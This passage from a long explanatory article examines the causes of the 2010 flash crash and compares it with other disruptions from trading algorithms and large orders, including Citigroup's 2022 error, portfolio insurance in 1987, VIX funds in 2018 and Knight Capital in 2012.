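Inventory limits can produce feedback without any algorithm that follows volume. When an intermediary holds more contracts than it wants, it sells some, which lowers the price and leaves the next intermediary with the same problem. Kirilenko and colleagues estimated how quickly this happens by comparing holdings with changes in holdings, second by second. High-frequency traders sold off about 0.5% of their position each second, enough to halve it in about 140 seconds, and the rate was the same on 6 May as on the days before. Market makers normally took about 175 seconds to halve their positions, but only about 90 seconds on 6 May.

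Faster turnover of this kind adds to volume, so it would also have made the 9% rule sell more. But the estimate covers the whole day, and during the fall the market makers as a group did not sell the contracts they had bought in its early minutes until after the halt.

Another feedback loop runs through the order book. Market makers, who keep offering to buy and sell, have to be paid for the risk, and Kirilenko and colleagues argue that faster firms raise the cost of market making by taking the last good prices first. Slower market makers respond by holding smaller positions, so they can absorb little of a large sale. The price then has to drop further to bring in buyers, and the bigger price swings lead some market makers to stop quoting, which they were free to do in the E-mini.

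The evidence for this loop is thinner than the evidence on inventories. The study's data cover completed trades, so they do not show which waiting orders firms cancelled. The researchers also say they could not directly estimate the cost that fast firms impose on market makers, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results came out.

Chains of stop-loss orders form a third loop. The Stop Logic safeguard was set to pause trading when such a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points. It activated at 2:45:28, which suggests that a chain of stop orders lay just below the market. If those orders had traded, the program would have counted them as volume and sold more contracts equal to 9% of that volume.

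Arbitrage normally works against all of these loops, because an arbitrageur who buys an E-mini and sells shares takes the contract out of circulation. Opportunistic traders, the group that includes arbitrageurs, took on about 31,000 contracts during the fall, more than a third of the fundamental sellers' net sales. Menkveld and Yueshen report what they call suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down during the crash. When that happens, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in its own market, which can be extremely costly. In the model's terms, contracts that arbitrageurs no longer remove stay in circulation, each one trades more times before someone keeps it, and a rule that follows volume sells faster.

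## How much of the crash did the sell program cause?

According to the official account, the sell program triggered the crash, meaning that it set the crash off at that moment. An event can trigger a crash that would have happened without it, so a trigger need not be a necessary condition (what lawyers call a but-for cause). It also need not be sufficient, because the crash may depend on other conditions too. A dropped match that starts a forest fire was not necessary if lightning was about to strike the same spot, and it was not sufficient if the forest also had to be dry.

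Nobody can rerun the afternoon of 6 May without the sale. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, add that outside researchers cannot see the code of the other algorithms active that day, and that several possible causes were present at once. Economists have therefore studied the sale's effect indirectly, by comparing 6 May with other days, the order with other orders, and the seller's trades with what other traders did next.

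### What intermediaries were willing to hold

Kirilenko and colleagues have the most complete record of who traded. Their data cover every regular E-mini transaction during the trading day from 3 to 6 May, with the accounts on both sides, the time to the second, and a flag showing which order had been waiting in the book. The data include more than 15,000 accounts.

The E-mini market has no designated market makers, so the researchers classified accounts by how they traded. An intermediary had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, hold an end-of-day position that averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume, and stay close to that closing position during the day. The 16 most active intermediaries became the high-frequency group, and the rest became market makers. The classification used only data from 3 to 5 May, so an intermediary that bought heavily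 on 6 May would have stayed in its category. The method therefore did not guarantee the finding that no intermediary did so.

High-frequency traders held no more than about 4,000 contracts at any point in the four days, and market makers no more than 1,500, while the sell program sold 75,000. This fits a theory by the economists Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang in which a crash can happen without bad news. Being ready to trade all day is expensive, so intermediaries take on only enough risk to handle ordinary imbalances. When a much larger sale arrives, the price has to drop a long way before anyone will buy the rest.

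The researchers tested whether intermediaries behaved differently during the fall by relating second-by-second changes in their holdings to changes in price. On a normal day, high-frequency traders sold about 31 contracts in any second when the price dropped by one step of 0.25 points, while market makers bought about 15. During the fall, the high-frequency figure hardly changed, but market makers' purchases in the same second shrank to about one contract per step. Some of the market makers' response seems to have moved to later seconds.

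This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and the margin of error on the high-frequency figure is about 14 contracts in either direction, so the test could have missed a change of nearly half. The researchers also decline to draw causal conclusions from it, because prices and holdings affect each other.

High-frequency traders could still have contributed to the crash even though their trading pattern did not change. They normally sold as the price fell, which can do more harm when few buyers remain than on a quiet day. In the 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others.

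The study shows why a sale of that size would strain the market, but it does not isolate the sell program's effect. To protect confidentiality, the researchers grouped accounts into categories, so the fund's trades are mixed in with those of about 1,275 other fundamental sellers. The study also does not independently support the official report, because CFTC and SEC staff based part of their account of the E-mini on an early version of the study, and several of its researchers had worked for the CFTC.

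### Was the order too small to matter?

CME Group responded to the official report by saying that the orders were legitimate and made up a small share of trading (75,000 contracts, or about 1.5% of the 5.1 million traded that day). Both points are true, but legitimate orders can still move the price.

The program's share of volume also understates how much its order mattered, because so much of the volume was resale. Between 2:32 and the halt, the program made only 7% of all sales. With trading between intermediaries netted out, using the published totals for each type of trader, its 35,000 contracts were about 42% of the selling groups' combined net sales to the buying groups.

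Kyle and Obizhaeva argue more generally against the idea that the order was too small to cause the crash. Under the conventional view they describe, selling 1% of all existing shares lowers the price by no more than 1%. The program sold index exposure they value at $4.37 billion in a market worth about $15 trillion, so on this view the price should have fallen by at most 0.03%. They think this small estimate is why so many people blamed high-frequency traders instead.

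Their alternative uses what they call business time, measured by how often new trading decisions arrive instead of by the clock. In a stock near the bottom of the S&P 500, someone makes an independent decision to trade a substantial amount roughly every four minutes. In the stock market as a whole, including index futures, such a decision arrives about every second, or 225 times as often. By this measure, selling 5% of a day's volume in the whole market is comparable to selling 5% of daily volume in the single stock every day for 225 days. A given share of a day's volume should therefore move the price more in a busier market, which is the reverse of what most traders assume.

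To turn this into a number, they used more than 400,000 orders from 2001 to 2005, which institutions had placed when moving a portfolio from one manager to another. These orders are useful because the decision to move a portfolio usually has little to do with where a particular share price is heading. Their formula can be written as

impact ≈ 0.05% × S × (dollar volume ÷ benchmark volume)^(1/3) × (volatility ÷ benchmark volatility)^(4/3)

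where S is the order as a percentage of a day's volume. The benchmark is a stock that trades 40 million dollars a day with daily volatility of 2%.

For 6 May, Kyle and Obizhaeva combined the stock and E-mini markets, which together had traded about $293 billion a day over the previous month. The sell program was 1.49% of that, so S is 1.49, and an order of the same relative size in the benchmark stock would have moved its price by about 0.07%. After adjustment for inflation, the combined market was about 6,600 times as large as the benchmark, and the cube root of that is 18.8. The combined market's daily volatility was 1.07%, which gives a factor of 0.43. Multiplying 0.07%, 18.8 and 0.43, before rounding, gives a predicted price impact of 0.61%.

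The E-mini actually fell 5.12% between 2:40 and 2:45, more than eight times as much. Other ways of estimating the effect of the order give widely different answers:

| Method | Predicted fall |
|---|---|
| Conventional view | 0.03% |
| Square-root law, with the same volume and volatility | 0.13% |
| Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula | 0.61% |
| The formula with 2% volatility or less integrated markets | 0.76% to 2.91% |
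| The formula, multiplied by 15 for speed | 9.2% |
| Actual fall, 2:40 to 2:45 p.m. | 5.12% |

The formula has no term for speed, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that speed explains the gap. The formula is based on orders that portfolio managers spread over days or weeks to keep costs low. The fund sold around fifteen times as fast as the sellers in the two earlier programs of similar size. In a related model that Kyle and Obizhaeva developed with Yajun Wang, the price drops temporarily in proportion to the speed of selling, which would account for the V shape of the crash.

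But multiplying 0.61% by 15 gives 9.2%, which is well above the actual fall, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The formula also uses all 75,000 contracts, although the program had sold only 35,000 when the price reached its low. With 35,000, the basic prediction drops to 0.28% and the speed-adjusted one to 4.3%. The adjusted figure is close to the actual fall, but the calculation is a weak test because reasonable choices can produce anything from 0.3% to 9%.

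The program sold fastest after the halt, while the price was rising, which also makes it harder to attribute the crash to the program. In the model, the price can rise during such selling because traders take very fast selling as a sign that terrible news is about to come out. They lower their prices at once, then raise them again when no news arrives, even if the selling continues. Some firms did suspect bad news that afternoon, but no study has measured how many, or whether they were reacting to this seller.

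The formula's accuracy also varies for other crashes. It predicts a 46% fall for the crash of 1929, when prices fell 25%. For January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale sold off a rogue trader's positions, it predicts a 10.8% fall, and European shares fell 9.4%. It seems to give the right order of magnitude for large sales spread over days but to do much worse for sales that last minutes. By this formula, the sell program's order was not trivially small, but its size alone explains only a small part of the fall.

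### What the seller's own trades show

Unlike other researchers, Menkveld and Yueshen had a record of the fund's own trades, which they obtained from Waddell & Reed. If Nanex were right that the seller only posted waiting orders, the program would not have removed any buy orders from the book, and other traders alone would have emptied it.

Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the sell orders were market orders, which rules out Nanex's claim in its absolute form. But the other half were limit orders, so the program took fewer bids than "sold 35,000 contracts" suggests, even if waiting orders also put some pressure on the price.

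An early version of the research went further in the seller's favour. Themis Trading's *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013), a blog post by a brokerage that doubted the official report, quotes that version's conclusion. Menkveld reported that the seller's trades had not directly caused any of the steep price drops before the halt, but that about 300 milliseconds after those trades, other traders sold heavily and the price fell sharply. He suggested that the crash came from the interaction of several traders and could not be blamed on any one of them.

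If fast traders noticed the fund's selling and sold in response, the fund's own orders did not directly cause the drops, but the drops might not have happened without them. A delay of 300 milliseconds is long for a computer and too short for most people, so it is consistent with algorithms reacting to a trade. It is also consistent with traders all reacting to something else, such as a fall in another market, so the timing cannot show which explanation is right.

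The early version also conflicts with the official staff description of the algorithm as ignoring price. Menkveld found that a volume target drove the selling but that the seller "did not follow it blindly" and timed trades to benefit from brief price rises. Both accounts could be true if the program set its total from volume alone and then placed some orders slightly above the market, where brief rises would fill them. Even so, "without regard to price" describes how much the program tried to sell in a minute better than it describes each order.

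### When arbitrage stopped working

The version of the study published in a journal in 2019 had shifted its emphasis to the breakdown of arbitrage and what it cost the seller. Menkveld and Yueshen could estimate that cost from the fund's own trades.

Yueshen's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, a general-audience article in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that at the widest gap, sellers were offering E-minis at more than 1% below the bid for SPY. Arbitrageurs would normally close such a gap almost at once. The fund sold most of its contracts during this period. Yueshen calls it a victim of the crash and estimates that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling then, or roughly 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the sale.

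Yueshen reports that prices for the same share diverged between trading venues shortly before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. This ordering is the best evidence that a breakdown in arbitrage was a cause of the crash. It isn't conclusive, because whatever made firms stop trading could also have driven the venues' prices apart first and brought them down a little later.

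The breakdown in arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY came too late to explain how the E-mini's steep fall began. Aldrich and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen date the breakdown to about 2:44:27 and the recovery of normal pricing to 2:53:33. By 2:44:27 the program had been selling for twelve minutes and the E-mini had fallen about 3% since 2:41. Broken arbitrage can help explain the last minute before the halt, when the fall was fastest, and the E-mini's slow recovery compared with SPY.

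Aldrich and colleagues also studied this link, using records accurate to the millisecond to measure how orders for SPY on Nasdaq changed after each change in the E-mini price in Chicago. Orders normally began to respond within seven or eight milliseconds, about the time a signal takes to travel between the two exchanges. They kept responding until the halt, even after prices had diverged. In the eight minutes after the halt, they showed no measurable response.

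So firms were still watching the E-mini and adjusting their SPY orders while the gap opened, but not enough of them were trading to close it. Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that they had reached their position limits. An arbitrageur who buys E-minis and sells SPY has little overall risk, but the two positions are held at different exchanges, and the firms that guarantee its trades limit each one separately. These positions normally shrink again as prices move both ways, but in this one-way fall they kept growing until the arbitrageurs reached their limits. If this is right, the sell program and everyone else selling E-minis helped to push the arbitrageurs to those limits, because the arbitrageurs bought part of what they sold.

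Kyle and Obizhaeva treat futures and shares as one large market in their estimate, which is reasonable only while arbitrage connects the two. Their higher estimates, up to 2.91%, come partly from assuming a weaker connection.

### The state of the market before the sale

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that market conditions had been deteriorating for hours before the crash. They used a measure called VPIN, which divides trading into blocks of equal volume and measures how one-sided each block is. If sellers started 700 of the 1,000 trades in a block and buyers started 300, the imbalance is 400/1,000, or 0.4. VPIN averages this over many recent blocks. A high value means that market makers are probably losing money to better-informed traders and may soon withdraw, a condition they call toxic order flow. They found that VPIN was abnormally high during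 those hours.

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014. They recalculated VPIN and found that it peaked after the crash, not before. In their analysis, it predicted volatility mainly because it rises mechanically with trading volume, so it added little information beyond volume itself. VPIN is therefore weak evidence that the market was about to crash even without the sell program.

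Buy orders in the E-mini had fallen by 55% before the sale began, so the order book shows directly, without VPIN, that the market was fragile. The sell program's role in the crash depends on whether a market in that state would have crashed without it.

Aldrich and colleagues compare the crash of 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when the E-mini exchange handled more order messages than on any previous day, during another period of severe market stress. Between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m., the price followed almost the same path on both days, but in 2011 it did not suddenly plunge and recover, even though message traffic was similar or higher. A stressed and very busy market can evidently avoid a flash crash. But this compares only two days, and the researchers do not report what large orders were in the market on the second.

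They also found that reports of SPY trades on 6 May arrived later and later as the crash began, so the prices on some traders' screens were out of date. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began marking those trades as late, and the recovery started almost immediately afterwards. Traders who could not trust the prices they saw would have had good reason to stop buying. They describe this finding as preliminary, because heavy trading could equally have caused the delays.

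### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the US Department of Justice and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, of spoofing the market for years and of contributing to the flash crash. If Sarao was the main cause, the crash would be an example of harm done by a deceptive trader, not by the fund's algorithm, whose objective was benign.

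According to the government, Sarao used a program that placed large sell orders a few steps above the market price and kept moving them as the price changed, so that they would not trade. Aldrich and colleagues describe the usual pattern as 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh best prices, or 2,400 in all. Terrence Hendershott, an economist who analysed the data for the CFTC, found that such imbalances affected later prices.

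Sarao faced 22 criminal charges. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a federal judge in Chicago sentenced him to the roughly four months he had already served in a British prison, plus a year of home detention.

The plea does not establish that he caused the crash. Both offences concern deception, regardless of its effect on the market, and Congress did not ban spoofing until July 2010, two months after the crash. According to the criminal complaint, he switched off the program at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. His orders could have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, but he was not using the program to add fake orders while the price collapsed.

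Aldrich and colleagues examined the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini book. They found that sell orders outnumbered buy orders by far more than usual in the half hour before the crash, and that the excess was at the fifth best price and beyond. This is consistent with what Sarao was accused of, but the market did not crash on several days in late April and early May that had similar imbalances.

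They then used data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 to measure how the price moved in the five seconds after each change in the imbalance. An extra 2,400 sell orders at the fourth to seventh best prices lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points. The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the halt, about 37,000 times as much. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left 6 May out of the sample. A second model, which followed the effects for about two minutes, also found only very small ones.

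The method estimates an average effect over mostly ordinary days, and 6 May was not ordinary. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula has the same limitation when applied to the sell program, and its estimate also falls short of the actual drop, by a factor of about eight. The program's speed and a thin order book could plausibly explain that gap. The factor of 37,000 for Sarao's orders is much harder to explain, even allowing for how long they stayed in the market and for algorithms that may have been looking for signals deep in the book.

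Aldrich and colleagues conclude that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause of the crash, and that even if he was, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. They don't claim that he had no effect. They write that the market may have been near a critical point, where any of millions of actions could have set off a collapse. If so, the sell program may have triggered the crash without being necessary for it.

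### Trigger, necessary condition or sufficient condition

The sale alone was not enough to cause the crash. The same fund and another seller had each sold a comparable number of contracts within the previous year without a crash. The sale of 6 May differed in its speed and in the state of the market. Aldrich and colleagues argue that the sale and the day's market conditions together are enough to explain the crash, which is the strongest support for the official report in any of the studies.

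The researchers support the official account partly with a simulation of three traders, two of them high-frequency firms and the third standing for everyone else. In the model, the risk of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who take orders out of the book to ordinary investors. A large sale can then cause a crash without any news. The simulation shows that the mechanism in the official account could produce a crash, but not that it did so on 6 May, and the researchers say that other explanations are possible.

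It is harder to determine whether the crash would have happened without the sale. Between 2:32 and the halt, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000. Without it, if everything else had stayed the same, fundamental buying and selling would have roughly balanced, leaving almost no contracts for intermediaries to hold.

But without the program, other trading would have changed too. Some buyers came in only because the price had dropped, and some of the other sellers sold only because it was dropping, so there would have been fewer of both. One could also do the same subtraction with any other 35,000 of the 94,000 contracts that fundamental sellers sold in those minutes. The program stands out because a single trader made the decision and could easily have made a different one.

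The case for calling the sell program the trigger is better. It was the largest single source of net selling that the studies identify, it began nine minutes before the steepest fall, and other traders' sales followed its trades within a fraction of a second. This doesn't prove that the program triggered the crash, since the price was already falling when it started and news from Greece had made investors nervous. INSEAD Knowledge still lists a large sell order, a technical fault and a fraudulent trader as possible causes, and Yueshen writes that the true cause is not understood.

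No study supports a precise percentage for the program's share of the fall. A sale of that size, made at an ordinary pace, would probably have lowered the price by well under 1%. The rest of the 5% came from the speed of the sale, which was the only one of these factors the fund controlled, and from other investors' selling, the thin order book and the withdrawal of firms that normally keep markets connected. The available data do not separate these effects.

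## Have other execution algorithms disrupted markets without seeking to?

Several have, and the best-documented case since 2010 also began with a hedge. On 2 May 2022 Citigroup's London business sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake, and prices across Europe dropped sharply and recovered within minutes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the firm, and their notices trace the order almost second by second. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms.

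### Citigroup's mistaken basket

That morning a client's request to sell 24,800 futures on a world share index left Citigroup exposed to a fall in shares. A trader set out to offset part of the risk, starting with a sale of 58 million dollars of European shares, but typed 58 million into the order system's box for the number of index units instead of the box for the value of the sale. One unit was worth about 7,684 dollars, so the system built an order to sell 444 billion dollars of shares in 349 companies, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

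A coincidence hid the mistake. One field on the screen normally showed the order's value, calculated as the number of units times the previous day's index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used −1 instead, and the field showed 58 million with a minus sign. The trader expected that figure for a sale and carried on. According to the PRA, other fields showed the true total, but the trader checked only this one.

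The trader then overrode a long list of warnings. One of them concerned the basket's total value, but the system had no hard block on that total, meaning a limit that the trader could not override. Other controls stopped parts of the order at different points, as the FCA sets out:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
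| Rejected on arrival in the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Passed to the VWAP algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The algorithm began selling at 08:56:40 UK time and stopped at 09:10:30. By then it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the order it had received, because it was spreading the sales over the rest of the day.

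The FCA says the algorithm "performed as CGML expected" (CGML is Citigroup's London company). It took the size of the order as given and divided it up according to the usual pattern of trading. If a stock normally trades a million shares a day, 20,000 of them in a certain ten minutes, a VWAP schedule for a 1,000-share order would sell 20 shares in those ten minutes. For an order 7,600 times as large, the same schedule would require selling 152,000 shares, more than seven times the usual total for that period. Splitting an order produces small trades only if the whole order is small compared with a day's volume, and these orders were not. The FCA says that a limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume would have cancelled every order in the basket.

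The 2010 rule would have worked better against this particular mistake. An algorithm held to 9% of actual trading would have sold about 1,800 shares in those ten minutes, or somewhat more if its own sales raised the volume, however large the order was.

### Did the sale cause the European fall?

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK stood just over 4% below its previous close, including any losses from earlier that morning. The Nordic markets fell furthest, by about 8% in Sweden, 7% in Finland and 6.5% in Denmark. Fortune (2022) reported falls of over 5% in Belgium and about 3% in France and the Netherlands. London was closed for a public holiday, and holidays had also thinned trading elsewhere, according to *Citi behind trade that caused brief European share plunge* (Jacobsen, Skydsgaard and Cruise, 2022).

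Both UK regulators say only that the sales "coincided" with the fall. They were punishing weak controls, so they did not need to prove what had moved prices. Nasdaq, which runs the Nordic exchanges, concluded that Citigroup had triggered the fall because its analysis showed that the bank was the largest seller in the market, according to the disciplinary decision in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Citigroup accepted responsibility. BaFin (2024), the German financial regulator, fined the bank's European company 12.975 million euros for inadequate controls on algorithmic trading. Banking Dive reports that BaFin believed the undetected mistake had disrupted the market.

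There is stronger evidence that Citigroup's selling started a fall in prices than that the 2010 sell program did, though the largest seller in a falling market is not always the one that started the fall. Citigroup sold in 13 countries at once, prices fell within minutes of the first sales, and no other cause has emerged. Early press reports blamed a miscalculated index of Swedish companies, but the regulators traced the sales to a basket that covered most of Europe.

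The price recovery is harder to match to the algorithm's selling. Nasdaq found that Nordic prices were back near their earlier level after about seven minutes, but the algorithm ran for several more minutes. At 09:07 the trader saw in a risk system a short position (a net sale) of 800 million dollars that was growing quickly. If that figure counted only the mistaken sales, the algorithm sold another 600 million dollars in its last three and a half minutes, about twice as fast as before.

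The 2010 program had also sold fastest during the rebound. In Citigroup's case, the suspensions may partly explain the rebound, because they eventually stopped most of the orders, including those in the shares that had fallen hardest. Buyers may also have decided that nothing had happened to justify the lower prices.

Citigroup's sales were about as large in dollar value as those that preceded the 2010 low, and took about as long. In 2010, the sell program sold 35,000 E-minis, worth roughly $1.9 billion, before the halt. Citigroup lost $48 million. Global Trading's *Citigroup blames fat finger for European market crash* reports that Sweden's main index closed 1.9% lower and the Europe-wide Stoxx 600 closed 1.5% lower, after falling by as much as 3%.

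### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance sold more as the price fell, whereas the Citigroup algorithm and the 2010 program did not use the price to decide how much to sell. Investment firms offered it to pension funds in the 1980s to keep a fund's value above a chosen floor. When shares fell, the firm sold index futures to reduce the fund's exposure, and when shares rose, it bought them back.

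Under a simple version of the rule, a fund worth 100 million dollars sets a floor of 90 million and holds shares worth five times the amount by which its value exceeds the floor. It starts with 50 million in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall 4%, the fund loses 2 million and the excess shrinks to 8 million. The fund should now hold 40 million in shares but has 48 million, so it sells 8 million. After another 4% fall, it sells a further 6.4 million.

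Portfolio insurance, which requires a fund to sell as the price falls, is prudent for one fund. If many funds follow the rule, their sales lower the price, and the lower price requires more sales. The 2010 program's sales could lead it to sell more only through trading volume, while portfolio insurance responded to the price directly.

The stock market fell more than 10% in the week before Monday 19 October 1987. The Brady Commission, the presidential task force that investigated the crash, estimated that portfolio insurers' rules should have led them to sell at least $12 billion of shares by that Friday. They had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, and some sold ahead of it. On the Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, and the S&P 500 index fell 20%.

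Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, denied that it could have caused the 1987 crash. They pointed out that the insurers' sales on 19 October came to 0.2% of the value of all US shares, and they doubted that selling one share in 500 could lower prices by 20%. Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz reached a similar conclusion in 1989, using a theoretical model to estimate that the sales during the whole crash would have lowered prices by about a hundredth of the actual fall.

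Kyle and Obizhaeva compare the sales with trading volume instead. Portfolio insurers sold 66.84% of an average day's volume during the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts a fall of 16.77% from sales of that size, but by their measure the actual fall was 32%. They suggest that failures in the market's trading systems, which the Brady Commission documented, made the fall larger than predicted.

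Both sides had a stake in the argument. Leland and Rubinstein were defending a strategy they had helped to create, and Kyle had worked on the staff of the Brady Commission. The estimate takes the insurers' sales as given, but they sold because prices were already falling, so it cannot explain what started the decline. If the formula is right, the sales account for roughly half of the fall, far more than Leland and Rubinstein thought possible.

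Three days later the S&P 500 futures dropped sharply again, this time for only minutes. The CFTC found large sell orders at the opening of trading, and the press named George Soros as the seller. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate the sales at 2.29% of a day's volume. By their formula, sales of that size would lower prices by 6.27%, but prices fell 22%. In 1987 brokers still traded futures by shouting orders across a trading floor, so a very fast sale could evidently cause a brief crash without an algorithm.

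### Volatility funds on 5 February 2018

A fund can also have to trade to keep a promise about its daily return. In 2018 some exchange-traded products promised the opposite of each day's change in the price of VIX futures, which are bets on how much the S&P 500 will move. Others promised twice the change. The calm markets of 2017 had made the inverse products very profitable, and investors had put billions of dollars into them.

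To keep such a promise, a fund has to adjust its position every day. Let A be its assets, L the promised multiple and r the day's change in the futures price. The fund begins with futures worth L × A, which become L × A × (1 + r). Its assets become A × (1 + L × r), so it now needs a position of L × A × (1 + L × r). The difference is what it has to trade:

purchase = L × (L − 1) × r × A

The formula gives 2 × r × A both for an inverse fund, where L is −1, and for a fund that promises double the change, where L is 2. Both have to buy when the price rises, even though one profits from the rise and the other loses. If the futures rise 20%, an inverse fund with 1 billion dollars of assets loses 200 million, and its short position grows to 1.2 billion. It needs a short position of 800 million, so it has to buy back 400 million.

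On Monday 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell 4.1%, and VIX futures rose during the day. Traders knew roughly how much the funds would have to buy before the day's settlement price for the futures was set at 4:15 p.m. The purchases pushed up the price, which meant the funds had to buy more. About 116,000 VIX futures traded in one minute at 4:08 p.m., which the Bank for International Settlements described as roughly a quarter of the entire market. The VIX itself closed at 37, up from 17 on the Friday, its largest one-day percentage rise.

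The largest inverse product, a Credit Suisse note, lost 96% of its value that day, and the bank soon closed it. In its quarterly review the following month, the Bank for International Settlements judged that the products' rebalancing was a key factor in the spike, along with trading by others who sought to profit from that rebalancing.

The funds' objective was benign, since they were trying only to deliver the return they had advertised. But other traders could tell from the funds' rule when they would buy. A VWAP order for a few thousand shares reveals much less, because other traders have to infer that it exists.

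There is good evidence that rebalancing moved VIX futures, but the size of its effect on share prices is less clear. Most of the S&P 500's fall that day came before the late surge in the futures, so the rebalancing could not have caused that part.

### When the software breaks its rule

The software in all these cases worked as its designers intended, unlike the software at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, on 1 August 2012. Knight had a router, a program that received customers' parent orders and sent child orders to the exchanges until each parent was complete. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician copied updated code to only seven of the firm's eight servers before a new exchange service began that morning.

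The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched the old function on again. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted traded shares, and had not checked whether the old function still worked afterward. The function therefore could not detect when an order was complete and kept sending child orders.

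Over about 45 minutes, Knight's router tried to fill 212 customer orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. This left Knight with unwanted positions, about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, and it lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight's algorithm had the harmless objective of filling customers' small orders. But the lesson from Knight differs from the others, because better testing or fully deploying the code would have prevented the loss. Testing would not have exposed the 2010 algorithm in the same way, since that algorithm did what it was built to do.

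The PRA's notice describes two smaller incidents at Citigroup. In January 2021 the firm switched off some checks that another of its systems already made, and a software bug also disabled the check for duplicate orders. That May, the system generated 1,066,493 child orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second, until staff stopped it. Many orders do not necessarily lead to many trades, and although the exchange noticed the abnormal behaviour, the notice records no disruption to the price.

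In May 2018 a client wanted to move shares from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup planned to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of the same company at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent an order to buy 2 million shares with no price limit. They did not see the rejected sale until after the closing auction.

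The trade was supposed to have no effect on the market, but the result was an unopposed purchase of about 85% of a normal day's volume. The closing price rose, then fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

### Large sales that passed quietly

We can learn little from these cases about how dangerous execution algorithms are in general, because investigators study the days when something goes wrong. Kyle and Obizhaeva chose their five crashes because data on the size of the selling had become public. They left out several others, including those of 1961 and 1989, for lack of such data.

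Large programs that ran without disrupting the market are also informative, but few are on record. In the year before the flash crash, the two E-mini programs similar in size to the one that day ran without a crash, but three programs are too few to estimate the risk.

In January 2008, Société Générale secretly sold 27.7% of an average day's volume, compared with 1.49% for the 2010 program. Prices fell a long way, but the market did not plunge and rebound within minutes. So slower selling does not seem to remove the effect of a large order, though it may turn a sudden gap into a slide, which gives other investors time to decide what the shares are worth.

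Ordinary orders disturb markets even less, as the low average cost that Beason and Wahal measured suggests. But most of the orders in their data were small, so that average offers little reassurance about the rare order large enough to strain a market. To estimate that risk, one would need to know how many very large algorithmic orders have been placed and how many ended in a disruption, and nobody has published those figures.

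### How often brief crashes occur, and who starts them

Brief crashes in single stocks are common, though how common depends on the definition. In *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) looked for prices that slid steadily in one direction over a short time. Their test divides the price's estimated trend within a short window by the usual size of its random movements. On 25 June 2013, for example, shares in the French engineering company Technip lost 2.35% in 15 minutes and then partly recovered, although no ten-second step in the fall was unusually large for that day.

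They found 148 such crashes in 37 large French stocks during 2013, an average of four per stock. None triggered a trading halt.

Gonçalves, Kräussl and Levin, in *Dark Trading and Financial Markets Stability*, used a looser test and found many more mini-flash crashes. They divided each day into short intervals and counted a crash whenever the largest price move in an interval, up or down, was more than seven standard deviations above that day's average. They found 221,005 in 1,342 stocks on the Nasdaq exchange from 2018 to 2020, or roughly one per stock per week.

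Most of these moves happened when at least 25 other stocks had one within two minutes. After removing those, the researchers had 30,942 moves left, about one per stock every seven weeks, and 55% of them were falls. On average, the price reversed 91.8% of the move within ten minutes.

Some of the events were probably quick reactions to news. Gonçalves and colleagues use the example of a 0.98% jump in Procter & Gamble shares at 2 p.m. on 21 March 2018, which took 26 seconds and about 633,000 dollars of trading. The Federal Reserve announced a rise in interest rates at the same time. The example still shows how little money can move a large company's shares when few orders are waiting in the book.

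Flash crashes also occur in broader markets. Bellia and colleagues cite earlier work that found they were frequent in futures on the S&P 500, gold, oil and US government debt. After the pound briefly collapsed in October 2016, the Bank for International Settlements described the event as part of "a series of flash events" in fast electronic markets.

Few datasets can show who starts a crash. The Nasdaq records that Gonçalves and colleagues used do not identify traders, but in the French data the market regulator had sorted traders into specialist high-frequency firms, investment banks with high-frequency activity, and everyone else. Orders were also marked to show whether a bank was trading for itself, for a client or as a market maker.

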